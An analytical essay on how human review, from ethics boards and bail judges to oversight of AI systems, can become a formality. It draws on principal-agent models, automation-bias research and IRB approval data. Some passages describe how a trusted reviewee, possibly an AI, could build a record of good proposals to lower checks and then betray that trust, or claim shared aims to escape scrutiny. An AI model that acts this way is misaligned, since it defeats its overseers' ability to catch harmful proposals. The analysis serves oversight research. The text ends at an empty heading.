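# How Human Review Becomes a Formality When the Reviewed Party Knows Better

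## The power to refuse and the argument that it fades

A cardiologist who wants to test a new combination of drugs on patients at her hospital cannot enrol anyone until a research ethics board approves the study. She has worked on these drugs for years. The board consists of a few doctors from other specialties, a lawyer, and someone from outside the hospital with no medical training. They have one afternoon to review her protocol and several others. They can refuse to approve the study even though they know less than she does about nearly everything in it.

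Arrangements like this exist throughout medicine, law and government, wherever a decision needs the consent of people who did not prepare it. One worry is that the less informed side ends up approving everything, so its power to refuse remains in the rules but has no effect. The worry has grown with computer tools that make better judgments than the people responsible for checking them.

A *reviewing body*, or reviewer, is the person or group whose approval a decision needs before it takes effect, here the ethics board. The *reviewee* is the person, office or system that makes the proposal, here the cardiologist. An *override* is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the recommendation, and a *veto* is an override that blocks a proposal. The board's recognised right to decide, including the right to refuse, is its *formal authority*. Economists distinguish this from *real authority*,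 which is actual control over the outcome.

*Assisted judgment* is judgment by a tool, or by a person with a tool's help. Pretrial release and correspondence chess show it more plainly than the ethics board does. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. The judge may go against the score. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the main international federation allows computer help. A player consults an engine much stronger than any human and then chooses which move to send. Engines and risk scores build up a track record that people can count. Ethics boards mostly lack one, since a study that the board refuses usually never runs.

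### The erosion argument

The case for expecting the reviewer's power to fade has four premises.

1. Assisted judgment becomes more accurate than the reviewer's own, and visibly so.
2. Most overrides are then mistakes.
3. Reviewers therefore stop overriding, and after a while they stop checking.
4. A veto that nobody uses loses the skill, the standing and the expectations that its use requires.

If all four premises hold, the power to refuse exists only on paper. Lawyers call this *desuetude*, the loss of a power's force through long disuse while the text that grants it stays the same. But a power can go unused for decades and still work when someone tries to use it. The argument needs premise 4 to rule out such a *dormant power*.

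Stefan Torges briefly covers the middle steps of the argument in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He expects heavy or even wholesale *deference* to AI systems (following another's judgment because one thinks it better than one's own) to become normal quickly on factual matters, because the systems would repeatedly prove right and people who deferred early would fare better than those who held back. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory draft of rules for AI advisers, similarly suggests that people who rely more on AI advice may be more successful and gain outsized influence. The draft still casts the AI as an adviser, "not a decision-maker", so the human would keep formal authority but have a growing incentive to follow the advice.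 Both pieces are forecasts without data on how fast deference would spread.

### Which premises are empirical

Premise 1, that assisted judgment becomes visibly more accurate, is an empirical claim whose truth varies by domain. It is beyond dispute for chess engines. But accuracy is visible only when there is a right answer and results arrive soon enough for someone to check judgments against them. A reviewer won't live long enough to check a decision about the next few centuries.

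Some decisions may have no right answer. Torges distinguishes learning, which makes one's beliefs more accurate, from what he calls becoming, which changes what one values and how one decides. An AI could simulate a wiser version of you and report what that person would want, but in his view the report is only one more input to a choice you still have to make. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) takes a similar position on choosing research questions. It follows the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that the people affected decide what counts as significant by deliberating about it.

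Premise 1 is therefore weakest for questions of value. Reviewers may still defer on those questions, because they respond to how accurate the advice seems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was correct. Apparent accuracy is enough to start the process described in premise 3, but it does not show that the overrides people give up were mistakes.

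Premise 2 is mostly arithmetic. Suppose each decision has two options, one of them right, and the reviewer overrides the recommendation whenever she disagrees with it. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the recommendation is right and *r* the share in which her own view is right. Cases where both are right count equally towards *a* and *r*, so *a* − *r* is the share of cases where only the recommendation is right, minus the share where only the reviewer is. If *a* is larger than *r*, the recommendation is right in more than half of all disagreements, however much the two sets of errors overlap.

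Suppose the recommendation is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, the reviewer is right in 800, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 260 cases, and the reviewer is right in 80 of those, or 31 per cent. If their errors never coincide, she is right in one in three disagreements, which is the highest share possible at these accuracy rates.

The arithmetic no longer applies once the reviewer is selective. Say she overrides only 30 times in those 1,000 cases, when she knows something the tool doesn't, and is right in 20. Her judgment is still worse on average, but most of her overrides are correct. So premise 2 follows from premise 1 only for a reviewer who backs her own view every time, and how actual reviewers behave is an empirical question. We also can't judge whether the right to override is worth having by counting mistakes, because one correct override may prevent more harm than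 several wrong ones cause. The relevant measure is *override value*, the gain or loss in outcomes from letting the reviewer override, compared with always following the recommendation. Researchers have tried to estimate it for bail judges.

Premise 3 joins two claims, that the reviewer stops overriding and that she stops checking, but the first can be true without the second. A reviewer who reads every file closely and approves every one has stopped overriding but is still checking. *Rubber-stamping* begins only when she approves without an examination that could have led her to refuse. One possible explanation for why she would stop checking is that she weighs the effort against the expected benefit. She checks when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that a check turns up a proposal she ought to refuse, *L* is the loss that her refusal would prevent and *c* is the time and effort of checking.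 Better recommendations lower *p*, so if *L* and *c* stay the same, she eventually stops. If the remaining errors are rarer but much worse, *L* rises, and she may have good reason to keep checking.

Actual reviewers are less calculating. Mitchell and colleagues look at AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask the user to approve some of them. After approving one prompt after another, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than its reliability warrants, has a similar effect. This supports the outcome described in premise 3, but for a different reason than the argument gives. These users check less because they are tired or overloaded, not because they have been convinced that their overrides were mistakes. Checking can therefore stop well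 before the tool is reliable enough to justify stopping.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where a reviewer is formally in place but cannot in practice judge independently. They point out that when most outputs go through unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be ceremonial. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how often review is ceremonial.

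Premise 4 is partly conceptual and partly empirical, and the empirical part concerns skill. Mitchell and colleagues trace the concern to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators lose more of the skill and awareness needed to step in as the system becomes able to do more. Much of the recent evidence they collect is about individuals, such as software developers who supervise coding agents, so it applies to a board or a court only by analogy.

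A board has standing when other people accept its refusal as an ordinary use of its office, and its veto can't block anything without that acceptance. If everyone came to regard a refusal as a malfunction to work around, the board would already have lost part of its veto, however skilled its members were. That is a claim about what a veto consists of, while whether long disuse destroys the acceptance is a historical question. One complication is that a veto may go unused because it works. Reviewees who expect a refusal change their proposals or never submit them, which political scientists call *anticipated reaction*. The argument that the power fades applies only to a veto that is idle because nobody examines the proposals any more.

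### Whether the loss would matter

Even if the power to refuse does fade, the loss could be harmless. If the cardiologist's protocols were always sound, a board that had forgotten how to refuse them would not harm her patients.

Some writers would go further and welcome the result. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. The blogger would wait until the systems are aligned (they pursue the aims people intend), coherent and well tested. After that, a fading human veto would be little cause for regret. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on AI in American government agencies, makes the milder point that systems truly aligned to the public good would need less oversight, and that oversight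 has social costs.

The argument that the power to refuse fades harmlessly depends on the reviewee being trustworthy. Yet that is one of the things a reviewer is there to find out, and the answer may not be visible from outside. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists among its open research questions how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation when an AI helps someone think through a decision about values. As long as that question stays open, nobody can verify that the reviewee is trustworthy.

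A separate objection applies even when the reviewed party is perfectly reliable. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues that even a correct choice by an AI would bypass the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about. It also concedes that human judgment can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. This is a good objection to abolishing the reviewer, but it gives much less support to keeping one who has stopped examining proposals, because no deliberation takes place in that case either.

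### Why the question comes up for AI

The erosion argument matters for ethics boards and bail judges, and it is now also used in discussions of the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity works out what it values before making irreversible choices. Torges recalls that when the philosopher Will MacAskill introduced the idea in 2018, he imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. Torges's impression is that thinkers in the field now seriously consider a reflection of weeks or months. He thinks we could get down to months only by handing almost all of the reflection to AI systems.

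Much of that work would be AI-assisted deliberation, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines as a computer system's ability to help people reflect on information and reach decisions they endorse on reflection. The system may offer arguments too complex for people to discover alone, or even to reason about fully afterwards. ARCHES compares the human to a busy executive who makes better decisions with the help of expert staff but is also open to manipulation by them, whether accidental or deliberate.

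One response is to reserve some decisions for human judgment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes "irreducible deliberation requirements", which would make people deliberate about certain high-impact choices themselves instead of simply adopting the recommendation of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better). The paper justifies these requirements on the grounds that deliberation "atrophies through disuse", which is close to premise 4, and does not claim that humans would choose better. It accepts that they would reduce efficiency. Different regions, sectors and generations would keep their own forums.

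AI systems would still process information for those forums and draw out its implications, so the people in them would have some help. A duty to deliberate is also weaker than a veto. The stricter arrangement adds an idea from *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, that human direction serves as a check independent of the systems whose proposals it judges. Together, the forums and this idea suggest a human body that works without AI help and can refuse what AI-assisted deliberators propose.

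Most designs give the humans more help than that. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would let courts and Congress question AI systems about an agency's decision, which narrows the gap in knowledge but creates the dependence that ARCHES describes. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, would limit AI in ethical deliberation to exploring possibilities and leave people to justify the decision. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) asks for human validation of AI-generated content, but also warns that citizens who let AI form their opinions may reason less well on their own. The validators would presumably be drawn from those same citizens. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing judgment to AI systems that stay corrigible, meaning open to correction, to a group of humans or a structure that humans ultimately run. The humans would then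 hold formal authority over systems they had already decided to defer to, so the erosion argument applies fully.

A review body that works without AI tools avoids some of these problems. Its members get regular practice, which helps counter the loss of skill in premise 4, and no AI adviser frames the question for them. But they don't benefit when the tools improve, so the gap in premise 1 widens each year and the pressure to defer grows.

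Isolation may itself do harm. In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that people let AI systems compete for money and security on their behalf, so that they can work out what they want without competition distorting their conclusions. Wei Dai replied that human deliberation may owe its progress to competition, and that without it a society's habits of reasoning could drift uncorrected. He thought failures of deliberation could easily forfeit more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that failures the wisest people alive could avoid would forfeit 10 per cent, and harder ones a further 10 per cent. Both were guessing, but Christiano, the more optimistic of the two, agrees that competition currently serves as a sanity check on deliberation and finds the prospect of losing it scary.

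## Formal authority and real authority

According to premise 3 of the erosion argument, the reviewer stops checking as recommendations improve. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model in which this can happen without anyone being biased or lazy. They had in mind bosses and subordinates, boards and managers, and thesis advisers and students. Their "principal" is the reviewer and their "agent" is the reviewee.

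### Why an uninformed reviewer approves

The two parties can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. At the start, the projects all look alike. Each would bring the reviewer some benefit and the reviewee some private benefit, such as easier work or a better career. Doing nothing brings both parties zero. For each party, at least one project is so bad that picking at random would be worse than doing nothing.

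When the reviewer holds formal authority, events run in this order:

1. Both parties investigate privately. Each either learns what every candidate would pay or learns nothing.
2. The reviewee proposes his favourite project if he has learned the payoffs. Otherwise he admits that he doesn't know.
3. The reviewer decides. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, even if that means overruling him. If she is uninformed, she approves his proposal.

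An uninformed reviewer approves the reviewee's proposal because her alternatives are worse. She would lose on average by choosing a project herself and gain nothing by refusing. His proposal benefits her on average because his interests partly overlap with hers. Aghion and Tirole say that the reviewee then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

They measure the overlap by a number α, called *congruence*. If her favourite project is worth *B* to her, his favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, one worth *B* to her and the other worth nothing to her. Congruence is then the probability that the project he prefers is also the one she would prefer if informed.

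### How much the reviewer checks

Let *E* be the probability that the reviewer becomes informed and *e* the probability that the reviewee does. Each party chooses its own probability and pays for it in time and effort, *g*(*E*) for her and *h*(*e*) for him. His favourite project is worth *b* to him, and hers is worth β*b* to him on average, so β is congruence seen from his side. The expected payoffs are:

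- Reviewer: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)
- Reviewee: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *h*(*e*)

With probability *E*, the reviewer knows the payoffs and gets *B*. With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the reviewed party knows them, so the reviewer approves his favourite option and gets α*B* on average. If neither knows the payoffs, nothing happens.

Each party adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Writing *g*′ and *h*′ for the cost of that last bit of effort, the first-order conditions are:

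- Reviewer: (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)
- Reviewee: (1 − *E*)*b* = *h*′(*e*)

The left side of her condition is what she gains by being informed. If she makes no effort, she can still expect α*eB* from approving what he proposes, so being informed adds only the remainder. This gain shrinks when he is better informed and when his interests are closer to hers.

For example, if *B* = 1, *g*(*E*) = *E*²/2, and *e* is taken as given, her condition becomes *E* = 1 − α*e*. The table shows what happens at α = 0.9 as the reviewee gets better at finding projects.

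| Reviewee informed (*e*) | Reviewer informed (*E*) | Reviewee has real authority, (1 − *E*)*e* | Proposals she overrules, *E*(1 − α) | Reviewer's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 5.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 2.8% | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 1.45% | 0.87 |

The reviewer's chance of being informed falls from 0.55 to 0.145 because she has less reason to look, and the reviewee goes from deciding fewer than a quarter of cases to four-fifths of them. Her right to overrule him, her stake and the cost of her effort all stay the same, and she knows α and *e* exactly.

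Lowering *E* also leaves her better off. If she kept it at 0.55 when *e* reached 0.95, her net payoff would be 0.78 instead of 0.87. So within the model she has no reason to regret losing real authority, and anyone who disagrees has to dispute one of the assumptions.

In the full model, *e* isn't fixed. The reviewee's condition shows that he works harder when the reviewer is less likely to step in, and his extra work gives her still less reason to investigate. The quadratic cost *E*²/2 can't represent this, because its marginal cost stays finite as *E* approaches 1, while Aghion and Tirole require it to become infinite. This doesn't matter while *e* is fixed, but if both sides had quadratic costs, the only stable outcome would be a reviewer who learns everything and a reviewee who does nothing.

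### Searching and checking

The example overstates how far checking declines, because most of what the reviewer gives up is searching for projects of her own. Her gain from being informed, 1 − α*e*, is the chance that the reviewee comes up with nothing, 1 − *e*, plus the chance that he proposes something she would overrule, *e*(1 − α). As *e* goes from 0.5 to 0.95, the first chance falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while the second rises from 0.05 to 0.095.

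An ethics board starts reviewing a study only after someone submits it. Aghion and Tirole also consider this sequence, and point out that *E* then doesn't depend on *e*. With the same numbers, the reviewer sets *E* = 1 − α, which is 0.1 however often the reviewee has something to propose.

A body like that loses real authority only if congruence rises. Better assisted judgment may well raise congruence. Every defendant gets a risk score, so a better score is one that points more often to the decision an informed judge would make. If α rises from 0.8 to 0.99, *E* falls from 0.2 to 0.01. Premise 3 still holds in this form, but it now depends on α, which is much harder to observe than whether a proposal has arrived.

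### Other causes of the shift

Aghion and Tirole go through several other things that move real authority to the reviewee while the reviewer keeps the formal kind.

*Overload.* Suppose the reviewer supervises *m* people and the burden on her depends on her total effort. In the worked example, her chance of being informed about any one of them is *E* = (1 − α*e*)/*m*. With *e* = 0.5, this drops from 0.55 for one reviewee to 0.055 for ten. Aghion and Tirole also find that an organisation does best with some overload. A boss who is too busy to interfere gives her subordinates a believable reason to show initiative, which she couldn't do just by planning to be away, because she can always come back to the office.

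When a decision is urgent, the reviewer investigates briefly or approves at once. If a product will soon be obsolete, for example, each week of investigation reduces the profit. A reviewee may therefore wait until time is short to submit a proposal she wouldn't like. But lateness can make her suspicious, and Aghion and Tirole leave open which effect is stronger. They remark that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the thesis arrives usually have to accept it.

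When a firm can measure results, it can pay the reviewee a bonus for them. The bonus makes the reviewee more likely to find a good project. It also comes out of the reviewer's profit, so she gains less by being informed and investigates less. Aghion and Tirole offer this as a reason General Electric's head office in the 1980s left mature businesses largely alone under strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

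When several reviewers share the benefit of a good decision, each is tempted to let the others do the reading. In the worked example with *e* = 0.5, two reviewers who each get half the benefit set *E* at about 0.22. The chance that at least one of them is informed is then 38 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for a single reviewer. Several reviewers can do better than one if effort gets harder very steeply, because several people doing a little each then learn more than one person could. The effect is harder to predict when reviewers want different things. They may each read more closely because they don't trust one another, or the reviewee may play them off against each other.

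*Lenient rules* appear in the paper's abstract, but the paper doesn't model them. According to a footnote, a principal can raise congruence by restricting what subordinates are allowed to do. By that reasoning, lenient rules would lower α, and the reviewer would check more. The abstract presumably refers to something else, perhaps rules that limit when a superior may step in.

Unlike the rest, *reputation* can lead a superior to accept a subordinate's choice even when she knows that she would have chosen otherwise. If she deals with a long series of subordinates, she may want to be known for overruling them only when a project would do real damage, so she lets lesser disagreements go. Aghion and Tirole note that this is not rubber-stamping.

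### A promise not to overrule

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, centres on that kind of restraint. Aghion and Tirole allow a principal to sign formal authority away, but Baker, Gibbons and Murphy think a boss inside a firm can't do this, because she keeps the legal right to overturn a subordinate's decision whatever she has told him. She can only promise not to use that right.

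The promise is useful to her because he searches harder when he expects her to approve what he finds. But sometimes he proposes something that would cost her *L*. If she blocks it, she saves *L* today, but he stops believing her and she loses the extra benefit *G* that his initiative would have brought every year from then on. At a yearly interest rate *i*, that stream is worth *G*/*i* today, so she keeps her word only if *L* ≤ *G*/*i*.

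Suppose *G* is 0.05 and *i* is 10 per cent, so that keeping the promise is worth 0.5 to her. She keeps it when a proposal would leave her 0.4 worse off, but breaks it when one would leave her 0.6 worse off. If she expects to leave soon, she discounts the future more heavily. At 25 per cent, keeping the promise is worth only 0.2, so she breaks it over the first proposal too.

A superior's promise to approve proposals is easier to believe when she doesn't know how each one would affect her. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy compare a superior who learns this before she decides with one who doesn't. The uninformed superior can't pick out the harmful proposals, so she is tempted to break her promise only if proposals are bad for her on average.

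A superior who keeps such a promise might approve everything for years, deliberately leaving her power unused, and then refuse when enough is at stake. This could describe a hospital that wants its cardiologists to keep proposing trials. It doesn't describe a judge with a risk score, because overruling a score doesn't discourage it. *G* is therefore zero, and the judge has no reason to go along with a recommendation she knows is wrong.

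### Do people behave like this?

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested a version of Aghion and Tirole's model in the laboratory. Participants played principal or agent, and the principal could first hand the decision right to the agent. Both then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which set their chance of learning what the projects were worth. More effort cost more money.

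The theory's main predictions about how behaviour changes with the payoffs held up, but its predictions of how much effort people would make and how often they would delegate did not. Whoever held the decision right put in substantially more effort than predicted, and this did not fade with practice. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those without the right made no effort, although a little would almost always have been profitable. Principals gave up the right in only about 40 per cent of the cases where doing so would have earned them more. They seem to have disliked being overruled by an agent, since they were less willing to delegate in the round after it happened.

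This result suggests that reviewers keep real authority longer than the model implies. But participants in the experiment set their effort by choosing a number and paying for it. They did not have to read dozens of protocols a month, so the experiment is much better evidence about how incentives affect checking than about how tedium does.

Aghion and Tirole also assume that the first moments of investigation take almost no effort, so *E* shrinks in their model but never reaches zero while α is below 1. Opening a real file takes some effort. Adding a constant marginal cost of 0.15 to the worked example changes *E* to 0.85 − α*e*, or zero if that is negative. *E* is then 0.40 at *e* = 0.5, and by *e* = 0.95 the reviewer has stopped investigating.

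*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system and check the output, or delegate it without checking. Her payoff is linear in how much she delegates, so her best choice is all or nothing. If she is poor at spotting AI errors, a slight improvement in the system can take her from doing the whole task herself to accepting its output unchecked. The model assumes no bias. The jump depends on the linear payoff, and it becomes gradual when the model includes a cost that rises with the amount delegated.

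Their model also separates the worker's stake from the institution's. Aghion and Tirole's reviewer collects *B* herself, whereas a member of an ethics board doesn't take the drug she reviews. A reviewer who feels only half of what is at stake sets *E* at half the level that would be best for the people she protects, at least with the quadratic cost. Paying her to care more gets harder as the tool improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that the cost of sustaining any effort through accuracy-based pay then grows without limit.

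Huang and colleagues illustrate the model by fitting it to one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases. With AI help, the clinician did so in 15, and the time per case fell by about a third. The AI alone did so in 14. The drop from 17 to 15 could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's quantities rather than to test it.

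### What the reviewer can see and refuse

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed reviewer knows about every option, including those the reviewee never mentioned. Actual reviewers often see only the options they are given. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. A manager could then study the proposal closely and still not learn which options were left out.

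*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) calls human approval substantive only when the reviewer can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override. These requirements are sensible, but they cover only what the reviewer is able to do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the reviewer can do all of this with effort but usually chooses not to.

The model's most important assumption for a veto is that even a proposal the reviewer would have overruled is no worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that this assumption is why her formal authority becomes useless when she is uninformed. In their counterexample, one project is harmful, and she can withhold approval until the reviewee shows her verifiable evidence that he is not proposing it.

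Suppose a good proposal would bring an uninformed reviewer a benefit *B*, a bad one would do her harm *L*, and the probability that a proposal is good is α. Approving blindly makes sense only when α*B* is greater than (1 − α)*L*. At α = 0.9, she should refuse by default once the harm is more than nine times the benefit. The value of her veto when interests may diverge therefore depends heavily on how much harm a bad proposal would do.

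### When congruence is uncertain

So far the reviewer has known α. Suppose instead that she believes it is 0.9 when it is 0.6. If she investigates only after a proposal arrives, she sets *E* at 0.1 when it should be 0.4. She then lets through a proposal she would have overruled 36 per cent of the time instead of 24. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate the AI similarly delegate too much.

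She would also be slow to notice the mistake. Suppose α really was 0.9 and then fell to 0.6 without her knowing. At *E* = 0.1, the share of proposals she finds reason to overrule would rise from one in 100 to one in 25. If she handles 50 a year, that is an increase from one case every two years to two a year, and she could easily put the first few down to bad luck. At *E* = 0.4 she would catch about eight a year, and the change would be hard to miss. She can also notice it from results when they come in quickly and are easy to read, as profits are in Aghion and Tirole's model. Otherwise she has only her own checks to go on, and she cut those back because she trusted the reviewee.

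A reviewee may exploit this. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are unclear. Reliable behaviour builds a reputation, and in some situations the person gains by betraying the trust it has earned. An honest reviewee would produce a long run of good proposals, but so would one who is waiting for a case that is worth losing the reviewer's trust. The run lowers *E* either way. This is a theoretical possibility, not evidence of how common such reviewees are.

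A reviewer can't establish whether the reviewee shares her aims just by asking him. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a better-informed sender whose interests differ from those of the person who acts on his message. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and he can convey more when the two parties' interests are closer. The receiver in this model knows how far apart their interests are. A reviewer who has to learn this from the reviewee's own reports is worse placed, because he can claim to share her aims whether or not he does, and anyone who wants fewer checks has reason to make that claim.

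Aghion and Tirole show that when both parties investigate at once, the reviewee gains from a better-informed reviewer only if β is greater than *e*. If β is 0.9, a reviewee who finds a project half the time (*e* = 0.5) would like her to know more, because her favourite is better for him than no project, but one who finds a project 95 per cent of the time (*e* = 0.95) would like her to know less. If she investigates only after he has proposed something, he never gains from her checks, whatever his success rate. The most capable reviewees therefore have the least reason to help her understand their proposals, unless their interests match hers almost completely.

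*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends that organisations base their trust in an AI system mainly on externally validated evidence, not on the system's stated confidence. This would deal with the problem of self-reports, but someone has to gather the evidence, and a reviewer who has rationally cut *E* to 0.01 investigates only one proposal in a hundred.

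## What a high approval rate shows

Outsiders can see how often a reviewer approves proposals, but they can't easily see how closely she checks them. An approval rate of 99 per cent doesn't prove that she has stopped reading. She would refuse 1 per cent of proposals if she examined all of them and one in a hundred was bad, or if she examined only one in ten and one in ten was bad. In the second case, she would let through nine bad proposals for each one she stopped.

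### Four explanations for the same number

A long run of approvals can't show whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping, because that depends on what she would have done with a bad proposal. A reviewer can also rubber-stamp one part of a proposal while examining another. An ethics board might study the doses in the cardiologist's protocol but take her medical licence on trust.

An attentive board will approve nearly everything if nearly everything it receives is sound, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that its review is a formality. Similarly, officials who rarely override a government algorithm may be deferring to it, or they may be checking its output and agreeing with it.

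Anticipated reaction also raises the approval rate, but it doesn't show in the board's records. Researchers write careful protocols because they expect the board to read them. If the board quietly stops reading, they will keep submitting careful protocols until they notice, and the approval rate will look the same throughout.

The board and the researcher bargain between submission and the final vote. The board asks for a lower dose or a clearer warning, the researcher agrees, and the board approves the revised protocol. Anyone who counts only final votes records an approval, even though the board overrode part of what the researcher wanted.

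A survey of mental health researchers gives some idea of how often they hold back studies because they expect a board to object. Bernard Fischer, a psychiatrist, asked 45 schizophrenia researchers and 63 depression researchers whether they would submit various ethically difficult studies to a board. According to Relias Media's *Study*, 57 per cent of the schizophrenia researchers and 22 per cent of the depression researchers would not submit a study on prisoners. Of the schizophrenia researchers who declined, 23 per cent gave the difficulty of getting board approval as a reason. For a trial comparing a standard drug with a placebo, 58 per cent of the schizophrenia researchers and 31 per cent of the depression researchers declined, mostly because they thought the trial unethical.

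So the researchers' own scruples seem to have held back more studies than fear of the board did, although they were answering questions about hypothetical cases. The two groups also reported similar approval rates for their real protocols, so those rates did not reflect the large difference in what they were willing to submit.

### What ethics boards decide

In the United States, a clinical trial of an experimental drug or device cannot legally begin until a research ethics board, called an *institutional review board* (IRB), approves it. The board can approve a protocol, require changes to it or reject it, and many boards also defer a decision until the researcher answers their questions.

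The American figures below come from the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a set of summaries whose compilers could not assess the quality of each study. The Thai figures come from Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues (2014), who examined their own faculty's two review panels in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*

| Boards | Sample | Approved unchanged | Refused | Other outcomes |
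|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues: 61 US institutions, 1974–75 | Projects of over 2,000 researchers | 44% | Not given | Changes or more information for 50%; no data for 6% |
| Chlebowski (1984): one US teaching hospital, 12 months | 168 protocols | 28% | 0 | Approval with comments for 64%; deferral for 8% |
| Cleary (1987): political science at US universities | 181 protocols | 88% | 0 | Approval after changes for 12% |
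| Adams and colleagues: Thai clinical panel, 2010–13 | 65 studies | At most 11% | 2% | Deferral for 13%; approval after revision for most |
| Adams and colleagues: Thai non-clinical panel, 2010–13 | 213 studies | At most 18% | 1% | Deferral for 1%; approval after revision for most |

Where the studies give a refusal rate, it is never above 2 per cent. The share of protocols approved unchanged ranges from about a tenth to nearly nine-tenths, so counting refusals misses most of the difference between boards. Low refusal rates are also normal for accredited boards. Adams and colleagues cite 2012 data from 183 organisations, in which only about one board in ten refused 2 per cent or more of its protocols.

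A board that refuses no studies may still stop some. Chlebowski's hospital board refused none of its 168 protocols but deferred 13. Researchers resubmitted nine of those, which the board approved, and dropped the other four. The summary does not say why they dropped them.

A board that has never asked for a change is more suspicious than one that has never rejected a project. In a 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards, Bernard Barber and colleagues found that 34 per cent had never done either. Some of those boards were only about three years old, and the researchers interviewed just one person at each institution. Still, it is hard to believe that a third of all boards had never received a project that needed changes.

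Frequent changes don't prove careful review either. Gray and colleagues found that 14 per cent of boards modified every study they received. A board might do this because it reads closely, or because it asks everyone for the same standard paragraph. Most changes concerned consent forms, and Gray's team found no significant difference in average readability or completeness between the original forms and the modified ones.

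The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a federal inquiry, re-examined 125 studies that boards had approved and federal agencies had funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people read the documents for each study and rated it from 1, for no ethical concerns, to 5, for serious ones. They gave 14 per cent a 4 or a 5, and all of those studies carried more than minimal risk. In the readers' judgment, these studies still had serious problems after approval. That doesn't mean the boards should have refused them, since a few changes might have fixed the problems.

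### Do boards retreat to the consent form?

Researchers know far more than the board about what a drug might do to a patient, but a lawyer or a layperson can tell whether a consent form is clear. If reviewers give up first where the gap in knowledge is widest, we would expect boards to examine scientific risk least and paperwork most.

In a study published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three protocols to 32 review boards at major universities, and 22 took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms much more consistently but disagreed about what was wrong with them.

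Most changes in Gray's sample concerned consent. In 1996 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that some boards spent only one or two minutes on each review, and often spent most of that time on the consent form. Both findings fit the claim that boards fall back on what they can judge.

The Thai data suggest the opposite. The clinical panel commented on research methods in 61 of 65 studies and on consent in the same number. The non-clinical panel commented on methods in 181 of 213 studies and on consent in only 112. "Methods" here covers recruitment and privacy as well as technical questions. The clinical panel questioned the scientific merit of the research question in only six studies, but it queried the sample size in 29, which takes some statistical knowledge. Nine of its 16 members were physicians, and it could call in outside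 experts, so it was less outmatched than many boards.

Boards may also avoid judging the science because they think it is someone else's job. The chair of one board in Goldman and Katz's test replied that judging scientific design was not part of a board's responsibility. Most of the researchers in Fischer's survey agreed. American rules make this view hard to defend, because a board must find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and to the importance of the knowledge the study might produce. A trial that can't answer its question produces no knowledge to set against the risk. Chlebowski's board deferred some protocols for this reason.

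The studies show that boards object to consent forms more reliably than to bad science, though some boards examine both. Nobody followed the same boards over time, so the studies don't show whether scientific review has weakened. They also don't show that boards handle consent well. The radiation committee's poor ratings often came from consent forms that promised too much, for example by suggesting that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when that was very unlikely.

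### What a fake proposal reveals

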